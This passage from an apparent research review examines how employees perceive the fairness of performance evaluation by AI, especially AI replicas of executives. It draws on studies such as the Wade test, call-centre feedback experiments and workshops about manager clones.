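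A company could avoid this by sending objections to someone who can change the rating and must reply. The project lead could then tell the replica about the officer's instruction at midnight, and she could confirm it in the morning.

### When a bad decision feels fair

All this research is about perceived fairness. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) say in *An integrative framework* that they study perceptions of justice rather than "any objective definition of justice". Colquitt and colleagues write that in their field an act counts as just if most people see it that way. By that definition, a replica that most employees considered fair would be fair even if it had misread every file. Whether it is actually fair depends on things such as whether the file was complete, whether the replica applied the officer's standard, and whether equally good work got equal scores.

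Employees can easily confuse fair procedures with fair treatment. *Justice perceptions of performance appraisal practices* surveyed 188 employees and found that they distinguished between fair outcomes, procedures, treatment and explanations in appraisals, but that their views of the four were highly correlated. Bobocel and Gosse argue that people who lack direct information about a procedure are likely to infer its fairness from how well someone treats them. The project lead can see that the replica's message is courteous and gives a reason, but he cannot see the base model or the passages that the replica retrieved.

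When people think a procedure is fair, their support for a decision depends less on whether it favours them, according to *High procedural fairness*. This helps when a company has to reject four good candidates because it has only one vacancy. But when the decision is wrong, the same effect may keep people from making the complaint that would have exposed the mistake.

A procedure that seems fair can also lead people to blame themselves. Bobocel and Gosse describe several studies in which people who got a bad result thought less of themselves if they considered the procedure fair, because they could not blame the result on a flawed process. In research by Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett, informative and considerate explanations made rejected applicants think better of the selection process but reduced their confidence in their abilities.

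For the project lead, this could do more harm than resentment would. If he believes the replica, he may decide that he reports problems too quickly and keep the next late delivery to himself. If he thought the evaluation was nonsense, he would at least keep following the officer's rule, which she had introduced because a hospital ward opened late.

A good procedure can only partly make up for a bad decision, and early research may have exaggerated how much a company can gain from procedure alone. Many early studies did not distinguish unfavourable outcomes from unfair ones. Skitka and colleagues separated the two in a meta-analysis of 89 samples, which Bobocel and Gosse also discuss, and found that unfair outcomes affected people's attitudes to the organisation at least as strongly as unfair procedures did.

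People's priorities can also change over time. Ambrose and Cropanzano followed university faculty through promotion and tenure decisions. The fairness of the procedure influenced faculty attitudes more before and soon after the decisions, but a year later the fairness of the outcome mattered more. By then the project lead might have watched a less capable colleague struggle in the job he wanted. A company that surveyed employees the week after their reviews could find them content with its replica and miss the resentment that came later. It would also miss any mistake the employees had believed, unless someone checked the files.

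## How workers judge evaluation by algorithms

Studies conflict on whether people consider evaluation by software fair. Employees in one field experiment considered AI fairer than the average manager, but people who read a short story about an algorithm evaluating a call-centre worker thought the algorithm was far less fair than a manager. None of the software in these studies imitated a particular leader.

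### How common such software is

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries. In the United States, about 90% of managers said their firms used software to evaluate workers. The figure was 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, according to *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a later OECD summary of the survey.

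The survey counted any software that set targets, kept a leaderboard, or rewarded or sanctioned performance, and some of it used no AI, so these figures don't show how many firms let AI judge people. More firms used software to reward good work (23%) than to sanction poor work (14%).

In the United States, 55% of firms monitored workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the trade-union body that advises the OECD.

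Most managers who used these tools liked them, and 60% said their own decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic. Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, so some managers at firms with safeguards must still have found accountability unclear.

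The OECD surveyed managers, whose answers are weak evidence of what their staff think. One hint of workers' opinions comes from firms that had not adopted the tools. In every country except the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting them, after cost.

### What people think an algorithm would miss

The best-known unfavourable evidence is Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). In September 2016, 228 Americans on an online work platform each read a short story in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision about a worker, then rated the decision's fairness from 1 to 7.

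| Decision in the story | Fairness when a manager decided | Fairness when an algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a maintenance task | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling someone in for a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | 6.11 | 3.39 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, but the last two are unlikely to be. Readers also trusted the algorithm's evaluation of the call-centre worker much less than the manager's (2.48 against 5.0). Lee had expected algorithms to seem fairer than managers at hiring and evaluation, because they are free of favouritism.

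The participants' explanations show why this prediction failed. Most who read about the algorithm's evaluation doubted that software could judge tone of voice or how people deal with each other. Some worried that a couple of bad days would lower the worker's score. Most who read about the manager assumed he could evaluate staff because it was his job. In the story about maintenance, some people said the algorithm might make an error, but nobody said the manager might.

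Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) call this kind of complaint reductionism in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, explains that it has two parts, the belief that an algorithm turns qualities into numbers and the belief that it ignores the circumstances in which someone worked. People therefore conclude that the algorithm decided on incomplete information and consider it less fair. In Leventhal's terms, a company that suppresses a manager's bias could lose more in perceived accuracy than it gains.

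A replica may seem less reductive than a score because it writes in sentences and can mention an angry client or a difficult quarter. But it can still miss context that isn't in the file, as it did with the hypothetical project lead.

Only 59 people in Lee's study read either version of the evaluation story, and none of them had anything at stake. They knew that the algorithm acted without human intervention, but not what it looked for in a call or how often it was wrong.

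### What happens when employees get real feedback from AI

People who have worked under an AI evaluator can judge it from experience. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which AI or human managers evaluated employees in a structured way, using a lot of data. Employees considered the AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager.

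Employees evaluated by AI performed better on average than those evaluated by managers, but the gap was smaller when the manager had a reputation for fairness. That reputation narrowed the gap more than accurate evaluations did, and accuracy helped less when employees considered the manager unfair.

An employee who knows that AI wrote her feedback reacts both to the feedback and to that knowledge. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated these two effects in an experiment at a large Asian finance company. The participants were 265 recently hired call-centre workers who phoned borrowers who were behind on their loans. Every day for a month, each worker received an email listing mistakes from five of the previous day's calls and suggesting better wording for each. AI wrote the emails for about half of the workers, and experienced managers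 reviewed the calls for the others. The company also decided at random whether to tell each worker that the feedback came from AI or from a manager, so about half were told something false.

The table shows how much the workers collected on an average day, in local currency:

| Who really gave the feedback | Workers told it came from AI | Workers told it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
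| Human managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Tong and colleagues call the difference between the rows the deployment effect. Workers who actually got AI feedback collected 12.9% more on average, whatever the company had told them. The difference between the columns is the disclosure effect, the change in people's reaction to the same message once they are told AI produced it. Workers who believed AI was evaluating them collected 5.4% less.

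A company that is honest with its staff has to compare the top left figure with the bottom right one. In that comparison, AI feedback still raised collections by 6.9%, although disclosure removed almost half of the possible benefit.

The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and gave nearly two suggestions per mistake instead of just over one. Tong and colleagues treat this as better feedback. The workers who received the AI's emails also brought in more money, which suggests that the longer lists were not just more pedantic.

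In a survey afterwards, workers who thought their feedback came from AI trusted its quality less and worried more that AI would replace them. Being told the feedback came from AI lowered trust by about 0.8 points, but actually getting AI feedback raised it by about 4.7 points on the same scale. Tong and colleagues conclude that employees are biased against AI, but the workers apparently recognised good feedback when they got it, although the label put them off a little.

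Disclosure clearly harmed workers who had been at the company for up to three months, but there was no reliable sign of harm among those who had been there longer. Tong and colleagues suggest that companies might use AI for veterans and human managers for novices. But the "veterans" had been there for seven months at most, and everybody in the experiment was between 18 and 22. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an engineer with twenty years' service would react to her first comments from a machine.

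In the experiment, only the personnel department could promote or dismiss anyone, not the AI or the managers. The results therefore support using AI to coach employees more than to judge them. They also do not justify hiding the use of AI from employees. There are legal rules on disclosure, and employees who discovered the deception might stop trusting any of their feedback.

### How a preset standard affects effort

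Some automated evaluations only check whether workers have reached a target set in advance, which requires no AI judgement. Strobel tested this online with 508 people, half of them as workers and half as managers. Each worker had 120 points, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give up as "effort". The manager received two points for every point the worker gave up. The worker earned a 120-point bonus for reaching a threshold that the manager had set.

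In both versions, a human manager set the threshold, and the bonus cost the manager nothing. The only difference was that the manager in the automated version had to set the threshold before seeing the worker's effort, rather than after, and so could not make allowances for someone who came close.

Workers gave up about 62 points in the ordinary version and 51 in the automated one. It made no significant difference whether the manager had chosen the automated process or the researchers had assigned it at random. Perceived unfairness does not seem to explain the gap either, since 84% of workers called the ordinary process fair and 81% called the automated one fair. However, the question was yes-or-no and could have missed a mild preference.

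Strobel's best explanation is that workers misjudged the standard. They expected managers to set a threshold almost 11 points lower in the automated version, perhaps to make up for its rigidity, and many aimed for that lower threshold. The thresholds managers actually set did not differ significantly between the versions.

If a replica is always polite and encouraging about drafts, employees may wrongly assume that it will be lenient when it rates them. A survey asking whether they thought the process was fair would not reveal this misunderstanding. Showing them examples of work that met the standard and work that fell short would be more useful.

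When managers in the experiment could choose, 78% preferred to see the effort first. Most wanted to make the decision themselves, like the managers in Raveendhran and colleagues' studies.

### Bad news from a machine

Executives may be most tempted to delegate criticism, and some researchers think AI is better at delivering it. An employee can dismiss a manager's criticism as prejudice or a bad mood, but would find it harder to believe that software has a grudge, and so might consider whether the criticism is true.

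Four Chinese experiments partly support this idea. *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which 128 people imagined working in a call centre and read that their performance was below the department's average. Those who received this feedback from an AI system rated their motivation to improve at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for those who received it from a sales manager.

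In the second experiment, 160 employees answered a question from what they believed was an aptitude test. Some forecast sales and others settled a dispute between colleagues. Whatever they wrote, they were then told that they had scored in the bottom 20%. AI criticism motivated people more than a human specialist's did on the forecasting question (5.71 against 4.60), but less on the dispute (5.63 against 6.13).

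In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues found that these differences depended on whether people blamed the poor result on themselves or on something outside their control. A fourth experiment, with feedback based on people's real answers, produced similar results. But all four measured what people said about their motivation, not whether they later did better. People may also want to improve because a verdict frightened them, even if they think it was unfair.

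*Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (2024) reports two studies in which German participants imagined getting praise or criticism for an important task from either an AI or a human supervisor. AI feedback motivated them less in both studies. In one, with 263 people, about half of them students, motivation was 3.6 out of 7 for AI feedback and 4.1 for human feedback. In the other, with 449 people, nearly all of whom had jobs, it was 3.7 and 4.2.

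In the first German study, the AI's praise did worse than the human supervisor's, but its criticism did slightly better. When the researchers repeated the study with the larger group, the supervisor did better with both.

Strobel describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet in which either a person or an algorithm dismissed one of two workers. Dismissed workers tended to react less badly when the algorithm made the choice, although this depended on the task. Those who kept their jobs generally worked better afterwards if a person had chosen them, though for most tasks the difference was too small to be reliable. If this is right, an executive who lets software deliver all her judgements might make the bad ones easier to accept but lose some of the improvement in work that would follow if she delivered the good ones herself.

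Giving software a human identity can also change how people take bad news. In Cui and Yasseri (2026), teams of three solved a puzzle, and then a manager gave one player a small bonus. Participants reacted more negatively when a female AI manager denied them the bonus, although the decision was the same. An executive replica always has such an identity, so reassuring results about impersonal software may not apply to it.

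### Why the results conflict

A common explanation is that people accept algorithms for measurable work and reject them for anything that needs human judgement. This fits Lee's four stories and Wang and colleagues' second experiment well. But it can't explain the sharpest disagreement, which is between Lee's study and that of Tong and colleagues, because both looked at nearly the same task, in which software analysed recordings of call-centre workers' conversations. Lee classed this as work requiring human skills, and a small group of people who tested her stories agreed. Tong and colleagues classed it as structured, since the company had a clear goal and a shared idea of what a good call sounded like.

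Whether work counts as measurable may therefore depend on what employees know about the standard. Lee's readers knew only that the algorithm considered "the content and tone" of the calls, while Tong and colleagues' workers could see each mistake highlighted in a transcript. A company might make a replica's comments more acceptable by tying them to particular passages in an employee's work. That would be much easier when the replica reviews a slide deck than when it judges whether someone is "ready for a leadership role".

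The studies that support this explanation disagree about how it works. In Lee's stories, people rated the manager about equally fair for assigning maintenance and for evaluating staff, but rated the algorithm much lower for evaluation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI's criticism was about equally motivating for both questions, but the human's criticism was less motivating when people had forecast sales. One study measured fairness and the other motivation, which may explain the difference. Still, the second result suggests that the choice of human evaluator can matter as much as the choice of AI.

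Whether the feedback is praise or criticism explains less of the difference in workers' reactions. The apparent advantage of AI criticism disappeared when the German researchers repeated their study. The emails in Tong and colleagues' experiment were also mostly criticism, listing workers' mistakes, and workers still did worse when they believed that AI had found the mistakes. Wang and colleagues based their imaginary call centre on that experiment, yet their participants said the AI motivated them more. How people expect to react in an imagined job may not reliably predict what they would do in a real one.

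A better explanation is that stories differ from real jobs. Researchers who use stories usually change only the name of the evaluator. This is good experimental practice, but it measures only the reaction to the label. A reader can't discover that the algorithm catches more mistakes than a manager would. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the label also did harm, as Lee's and the German results would suggest, but the workers still collected more with openly AI-written feedback because the feedback itself was better.

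A good first impression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for employees to value an executive replica's comments. Employees who dislike the idea may come to value the comments if these help them. But a replica that gives poor advice would have the disadvantage of being labelled as AI without the benefit that made up for it in the call centre. Employees would also have to be able to see that the comments are good. Call-centre workers could try the suggested wording the next day, whereas someone told that he lacks "strategic vision" may never find out whether that was true.

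The human manager used for comparison matters at least as much. Lee's readers imagined a manager and mostly assumed he was competent. Tong and colleagues' six managers each had to review about 110 calls a day, which left less than four and a half minutes per call even if they did nothing else for eight hours. The company limited the AI to the same number of calls, but time pressure did not affect it. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from the managers' workload.

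The studies of criticism also used different human evaluators. The German participants compared the AI with their supervisor, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants compared it with a sales manager in another department or a specialist they had never met. Employees may accept harsh criticism more readily from a supervisor who knows their work than from a stranger. Nobody tested this directly, but it fits the earlier finding that employees' reactions to appraisals depend heavily on their relationship with the rater.

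People who expect prejudice from humans also have a reason to prefer software. In experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, which Strobel summarises, workers were more likely to choose an algorithm over a human manager for a hiring decision if they knew that it ignored gender. Fumagalli and colleagues found that people considered human recruiters more biased and error-prone than algorithms, but that workers as a group had no clear preference because some wanted the human and others the algorithm. An average rating can hide such a split, and a company that replaced every supervisor's comments with a replica's would please one group and disappoint the other.

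Employees' reactions may also depend on how the company uses the evaluation. In *AI-Powered Performance Feedback*, Tsai argues that it matters whether a company uses AI feedback to develop people or to discipline them, and whether workers can challenge it and have a say in its design. Tsai draws on case studies, including one of a health-technology start-up where AI summarised colleagues' comments as a basis for conversation and did not directly affect pay. Case studies are weaker evidence than an experiment, but the limits on the AI in Tong and colleagues' call centre are consistent with this argument.

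The German studies suggest that people can find an AI's feedback reasonable and still not want the AI as a boss. Participants rated the AI's feedback only about 0.4 points out of 7 less accurate than the supervisor's. But when asked whether they would go back to the same source for more feedback, they rated the AI 1.6 points lower than the supervisor in the first study and 1.9 points lower in the second.

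To predict how its staff would react to evaluation by a replica, a company should compare it with the evaluation they would otherwise get. A junior analyst whose supervisor skims her work once a year might welcome detailed comments from an AI. A project lead who used to get an hour with the chief operating officer would probably feel he had lost something, even if the replica's comments were just as good.

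## How workers respond when the AI speaks as their leader

In the only known experiment in which a company's own staff judged messages from an AI trained on their leader, employees could barely tell the AI's answers from their chief executive's, and they rated an answer as less helpful if they thought AI wrote it. Other researchers have asked people to imagine a clone of their manager, studied supervisors who use AI, or studied software with human traits. No published study shows how employees react when a replica evaluates their real work.

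### The Wade test

In Alan Turing's test, a machine succeeds if people can't tell its messages from a human's. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) asked whether employees could tell an AI's messages from their own chief executive's. They named the test after the executive who took part, the head of a technology company with about 800 staff.

The researchers trained a language model on the executive's past communications, including emails and Slack messages. New employees had asked him 148 questions at an open session. The researchers chose ten of these and collected an answer to each from him and from the AI. They invited the whole company to guess who wrote each answer, and 105 people took part. About nine in ten had worked there for at least three years.

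These employees guessed correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of the executive's answers and 57% of the AI's. Newer staff, who had read less of his writing, might have done worse. The model is also more than two years old, and a current one would probably be harder to spot.

Employees rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, whoever the real author was. The belief may have lowered their opinion of the answer, or they may have found the answer unhelpful and concluded that AI had written it. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed a general audience public statements by various chief executives and AI imitations of them, and labelled some of each as AI-written. People rated answers with the AI label as less helpful even when an executive had written them, so the label itself lowered ratings. But this audience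 did not work for the executives, and both explanations could be true among employees.

The penalty also affected the executive's own answers. The employees mistook 39% of them for the AI's, and tended to think less of those answers as a result. If an executive lets a replica write to her staff, they may therefore value her own messages less too, because they can't be sure she wrote them.

The test provides little evidence about how workers respond to evaluation, because the AI answered general questions from new employees and did not comment on anyone's work. The researchers also measured helpfulness rather than legitimacy. An analyst might find a replica's comments on her slides useful and still object if it rated her performance.

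Choudhury and colleagues released their working paper in August 2024. No published experiment is known to have repeated theirs with feedback on employees' work, or to have followed staff who used a replica for months. Companies have started using replicas without this evidence. The sportswear company Salomon is experimenting with an AI persona of its chief executive, Guillaume Meyzenq, which about 40 people there can use, according to ABC 17 News. New hires use it most. That may be because they trust it more than their colleagues do, but they also have more questions and fewer people to ask.

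### Trust borrowed from the real manager

Hu and colleagues explored what people hope for and fear from a clone of their manager. They brought 13 managers and 10 workers together in six two-hour workshops. Each participant recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had made a difference, and imagined a clone in the manager's place. Participants then spent 15 minutes writing a story about it, and the rest of the group responded to each story as if they were in it.

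This method, called design fiction, can bring out concerns that a survey would not cover. It can't measure how common those concerns are, especially with 23 people, most of them under 33, whom the researchers had encouraged to think beyond today's technology. Some workers may also have held back because managers were in the room, although the researchers rotated the speaking order and invited workers to challenge the managers.

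One of the main ideas from the workshops is that workers who already trust their manager would start out trusting the manager's clone, because they know whom it represents. One participant predicted that people would be more open with a clone of someone they know than with a generic AI agent. Another thought that the system would not work well without an existing relationship. Both were managers, however, so they were guessing how their staff would feel.

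If trust transfers in this way, distrust probably does too. An employee who thinks the chief operating officer has favourites has no reason to expect better from a system trained on her messages. Trust in the executive can also do harm when the replica is wrong. The more the hypothetical project lead trusted the officer, the more likely he would be to believe her replica's mistaken claim that he reports problems too quickly.

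#### Feeling unworthy of the manager's time

The workers talked more about what they might lose. They liked the idea of a clone that could answer a quick question while the manager was travelling. But two said they would conclude that their work was unimportant if a manager sent a clone to a small meeting or a one-to-one conversation. A third said he would feel "unworthy of their manager's time", and asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him.

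For some, the loss was also practical. One worker pointed out that weekly updates and casual chats let her make a good impression and show her manager what she has achieved, which she would need to do to get promoted. A manager who delegated those conversations would know less about her when he evaluated her. Reading summaries of them might not make up for this. One manager's story ended with a boss who saw his staff as a schedule on a screen and couldn't remember the new employees' names.

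These fears apply most to line managers, whom most participants had in mind. A junior employee at a company the size of Meta would probably never have met with the chief executive, so a replica would not replace any meetings she had. She might even feel she had gained something. One worker in the workshops said approaching a clone would feel easier than sending her manager a "cold email". Another thought talking to one would make staff feel that someone was listening and would act. A system like Klarna's complaint line would disappoint her if nobody acted on what she said.

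People may still dislike the idea of a cloned chief executive. In *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?*, Carr reports a LinkedIn poll by Henley Business School. Only 3% of those who replied said that an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel more connected, while 68% said less and 23% said it would depend on how the company used it. This is weak evidence, since Carr calls it a quick straw poll and gives no sample size. But she makes a good point about timing. Meta was reportedly planning to cut a tenth of its jobs while spending billions on AI, and employees who fear for their jobs may not want to hear from a simulation of the person cutting them.

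#### Not knowing who is speaking

Two workers in Hu and colleagues' study said they often could not tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone, or whether the clone was relaying their own words accurately. In another worker's story, the clone did not remember her conversations with her real manager. The project lead had the same trouble with the officer's spoken instruction.

An employee who saw a label on the chat window would know that she was talking to software, but not whether the executive had heard about her project, agreed with the comment or would ever see her reply. One manager was comfortable with a clone that clarified what she had already said, but uneasy once it began "creating new responses". A replica that clearly separated quotations from its own inferences would help employees make the same distinction, though most comments on new work would have to be inferences.

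#### Taking the blame for following advice

Managers in the workshops feared coming back from a trip and being blamed for things their clones had said. Workers feared that they would be blamed instead. One said that if she revised her work on a clone's advice and it went wrong, she would probably be the one to "take the fall".

Her worry shows how even informal feedback could hurt an employee. Suppose an analyst cuts the risk section from a proposal because the president's replica called it too long, and her supervisor then marks her down for leaving it out. She could point to the replica's feedback, but her supervisor might answer that nobody made her listen to it. One manager had a related worry, that a leader might overturn a clone's instructions after the team had acted on them.

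#### Whether workers could refuse

One manager and one worker expected companies to replace people who refused to deal with replicas. Another worker thought refusal could succeed where talent was scarce. If workers do risk being replaced for refusing, regular use of a replica doesn't prove that they accept it, since some will use it only because they see no safe way to say no. Participants therefore suggested a protected right to ask for a human.

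Some workers saw advantages that a company might not have intended. One wanted to use the clone's memory as evidence when her boss said different things on different days. Another said she would support any technology that weakened the hierarchy between leaders and workers.

### When a supervisor sends feedback that AI wrote

The workshops suggest that people read meaning into a manager's absence, and an experiment from Hungary indicates how much this could matter. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 employees to imagine getting a performance review from a supervisor. The review always praised them for meeting deadlines and told them to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication, and only the description of how the supervisor had produced it differed.

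| What employees rated | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor changed nothing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the feedback | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.43 | 3.86 | 8% |
| Effect on performance | 5.19 | 4.82 | 4.68 | 4.29 | 10% |
| Effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 | 13% |
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 | 14% |
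| Commitment to the organisation | 4.57 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Willingness to ask the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 17% |
| Effect on the relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 | 21% |
| Closeness to the source of the feedback | 2.89 | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 | 24% |

Ratings are out of 7, except closeness, which is out of 5. The last column gives the effect size, which is the share of the variation in ratings that the four descriptions account for. By the usual convention, 6% is a medium effect and 14% is a large one. The descriptions did not clearly affect how much people expected to brood over the feedback.

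A rating of 4 means no change in performance, motivation or the relationship with the supervisor. Employees therefore expected unedited AI feedback to improve their work slightly but damage their motivation and that relationship. Similarly, people in the German studies of AI feedback found an AI's comments reasonable but did not want to go back to it for more.

The third version is closest to a replica that drafts evaluations for its principal to approve. Compared with unedited AI feedback, it clearly improved the relationship, the sense of closeness and people's willingness to ask for help, but it did not clearly improve their motivation or willingness to correct the mistake. Marót and colleagues add that this version still did worse than human-written feedback on some measures of the relationship. An executive who approves her replica's drafts might therefore recover only part of what she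 would lose by letting it write to staff without her review.

Feedback that the supervisor wrote and AI refined did not differ reliably from purely human feedback, but with only 42 to 56 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. This approach saves the least time, because the executive still has to evaluate the work herself.

The researchers warn that their results may overstate the effects in a real workplace, because the description of the supervisor's method was prominent and nobody's pay or relationship was at risk. Only 64% of participants later remembered correctly how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and the effects were generally larger among them. In Tong and colleagues' call centre, by contrast, the AI label had only a small effect on how much money employees collected.

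Participants' anxiety about AI did not help explain the results. Anxious participants expected to brood more over feedback from any source, but they were not especially put off by AI. Reassuring staff about AI in general might therefore do little to improve how they respond to a replica. Marót and colleagues suggest that the label changes how people see the source. A credible source knows the recipient's work, shares that knowledge honestly and cares about the recipient, but people may doubt that software is honest or caring.

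A replica might gain some of this credibility from the executive it imitates, whereas the AI in the Hungarian experiment imitated nobody. A fifth version of the scenario, in which the supervisor's AI had learned from her past reviews, would have been a simple way to test this.

The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes research by Coman in which 95% of people found a supervisor's message professional when it involved little AI, compared with 69% to 73% when the supervisor had relied on AI heavily. They took heavy use as a sign of laziness or a lack of care, particularly in congratulations and motivational messages. Praise matters mainly because it shows that a busy person noticed good work. A replica's "well done" does not show that the executive noticed, so praise may not be safe to delegate even though nobody will appeal against it.

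### When software has human traits

Some companies present AI as a colleague even when it does not copy a specific person. In a Boston Consulting Group study reported by Fortune (2026), nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee. Staff may not welcome this. In 2024 Lattice, a software company that had laid off 15% of its human staff, announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones. It withdrew some of the AI employees' "rights" after criticism.

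Human traits can nevertheless make people more forgiving. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, in which 258 and 248 employees imagined that a software manager had broken a promise. Some promises were transactional, which usually means money or another definite reward, and others were relational, such as support. People thought the outcome was less fair when the software broke a transactional promise, especially if it had few human traits. In the second study, they also saw the less human version as more rigid, which helped explain their reaction.

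An executive replica has more human traits than almost any other software. If it promised the project lead a promotion by spring and the promotion never came, he might resent this less than the same broken promise from an impersonal system, even though he would still not have the job. Fousiani and colleagues acknowledge that treating software as human could blur boundaries and undermine accountability. However, neither study used a copy of a real person. With a replica, the project lead might feel that the officer herself had broken her word, which could make him angrier.

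Which human traits the AI has also matters. In the first of two experiments in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, 1,157 people played an online puzzle game, after which an AI manager supposedly picked the best player for a 50-pence bonus. Some had read that the manager solved problems well and argued confidently for its ideas, while others had read that it struggled with complex problems and gave in to opposition.

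Whether people won the bonus explained about 5% of the variation in how fair they thought the manager was. The manager's description made no difference to winners' judgements, but it explained about 1% of the variation among those who did not win, who thought the manager described as competent was fairer. An executive's reputation might therefore make a low rating from her replica slightly easier to accept, but the rating itself would probably matter much more. Calling the manager "he" or "she" had no clear effect.

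In the second experiment, participants saw a computer-generated face and read no description. They considered feminine-looking managers more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly when the manager gave them the bonus. The researchers conclude that faces weaken the influence of competence cues. But these participants had no other cue, so the experiment can't show whether a face would outweigh what employees already know about an executive. It suggests that video replicas of two executives could get different reactions to the same words. A company that wants employees to concentrate on the comments has a reason to use a text-only replica.

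Some workshop participants also preferred less realism. One manager found a clone that perfectly reproduced someone's speech "uncanny and inauthentic". Two workers and another manager thought a cartoon or a glowing orb would seem less deceptive. One worker said a video double would also demand more of him, because he would feel he had to perform socially for it.

### Whether a replica needs a different kind of legitimacy

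Hu and colleagues argue that the legitimacy of a manager's AI clone depends on whether workers see it as an authentic extension of that manager. This relational standard differs from the procedural one workers apply to impersonal management software, which they judge by whether it is fair, transparent and predictable. Small departures from the manager's character could therefore damage trust in ways that procedural errors do not.

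This contrast relies on a narrow definition of procedure. Lind and Tyler, and Bies and Moag, included respect and people's standing in procedural justice, so a worker who feels unworthy of his manager's time has a procedural complaint. The appraisal studies also showed how much the relationship with the rater matters, and those raters were human supervisors.

The workshops provide evidence against a sharp division, because participants made procedural demands of a clone. They wanted to know the reasons for an AI's decisions and what data the company would collect about them. One insisted that a human must review any decision to hire, promote or dismiss someone.

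Workers can also have relational reactions to an AI that doesn't imitate a specific person. In the Hungarian experiment, which used such an AI, the label had its largest effects on employees' sense of closeness and on their relationship with the supervisor.

Hu and colleagues took their description of impersonal systems from earlier research, much of it on platform work such as ride-hailing, and did not ask anyone to compare such a system with a clone. A driver who has never had a human manager can hardly judge an app by how well it represents one, while an office worker who sees her manager every day might bring personal expectations to any software that manager uses. The difference in how workers respond to clones and impersonal systems could therefore have as much to do with their jobs as with the technology.

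Researchers could settle this with an experiment that gives employees the same evaluation from either a replica of their executive or an unnamed AI, and lets half of each group respond before it becomes final. They would also need to measure how much each employee trusted the executive beforehand. If the relational theory is right, prior trust should matter far more with the replica, and the chance to respond should matter less. If the difference is only one of degree, which seems more likely on the present evidence, trust and the chance to respond should both matter in each group.

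Under the theory, a replica can cause one problem that an impersonal system can't, by acting out of character. Suppose everyone at the hospital equipment company knows that the chief operating officer wants to hear about late deliveries, but her replica criticises someone for reporting one. Staff could dismiss the remark as a mistake if it came from an unnamed system, but hearing it from her replica may make them wonder whether she has changed her mind, or whether she ever wanted to hear about late deliveries.

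A company can't rely on a popular leader to make up for a poor process. Her popularity might keep employees from objecting to a replica's mistakes, but the mistakes would still affect their careers. A good process wouldn't be enough either if employees took the replica's existence as a sign of indifference. An expert quoted by Axios warned that avatars could suggest "a lack of accountability at the very top". Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, told Axios that he finds executive clones fascinating but probably wouldn't make one of himself. Box is instead working on agents that hold the knowledge of a whole business.

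### Whether to tell employees

Employees may value messages less if the company tells them that AI is speaking for their leader. But not telling them is deceptive and risks a worse reaction when they find out.

*The transparency dilemma*, a 2025 article by Schilke and Reimann that Marót and colleagues cite, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a feeling that using AI was not a legitimate way to do the work. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so concealing it appears to reduce trust only if it is discovered.

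The Wade test suggests that a company could often conceal a replica's authorship, at least for a while, if employees had only the writing to go by. But they would have other clues. An analyst might meet the president in a lift and thank him for his comments on a proposal he has never heard of. Engineers and personnel staff would also know about the replica, and any of them might mention it. The more employees the replica wrote to, the harder it would be to keep the secret.

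Employees who discovered a hidden replica would also doubt messages that the executive really had written. In the Wade test, employees knew that some of the answers came from AI, and they often suspected that the executive's own answers did too. After discovering a replica, employees would have much the same doubts about every message the executive had ever sent them. A vague announcement that "some messages from our leaders may involve AI" could have a similar effect, since it wouldn't identify which ones. Labelling each message from the replica, and promising that the executive wrote everything without a label, would better protect trust in the executive's own messages.

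An evaluation issued in an executive's name implies that she has considered the employee's work. If she hasn't, the employee has been misled about what the judgement is worth, even if it is accurate. Leaders have always used other people's words, and few employees would feel cheated to learn that someone else had drafted the annual address. Chief executives employ speechwriters and rarely say so, and the Rotman School of Management has published an assessment of ChatGPT as a tool for the same job. But an executive who delivers a speech has at least read it and chosen to say it.

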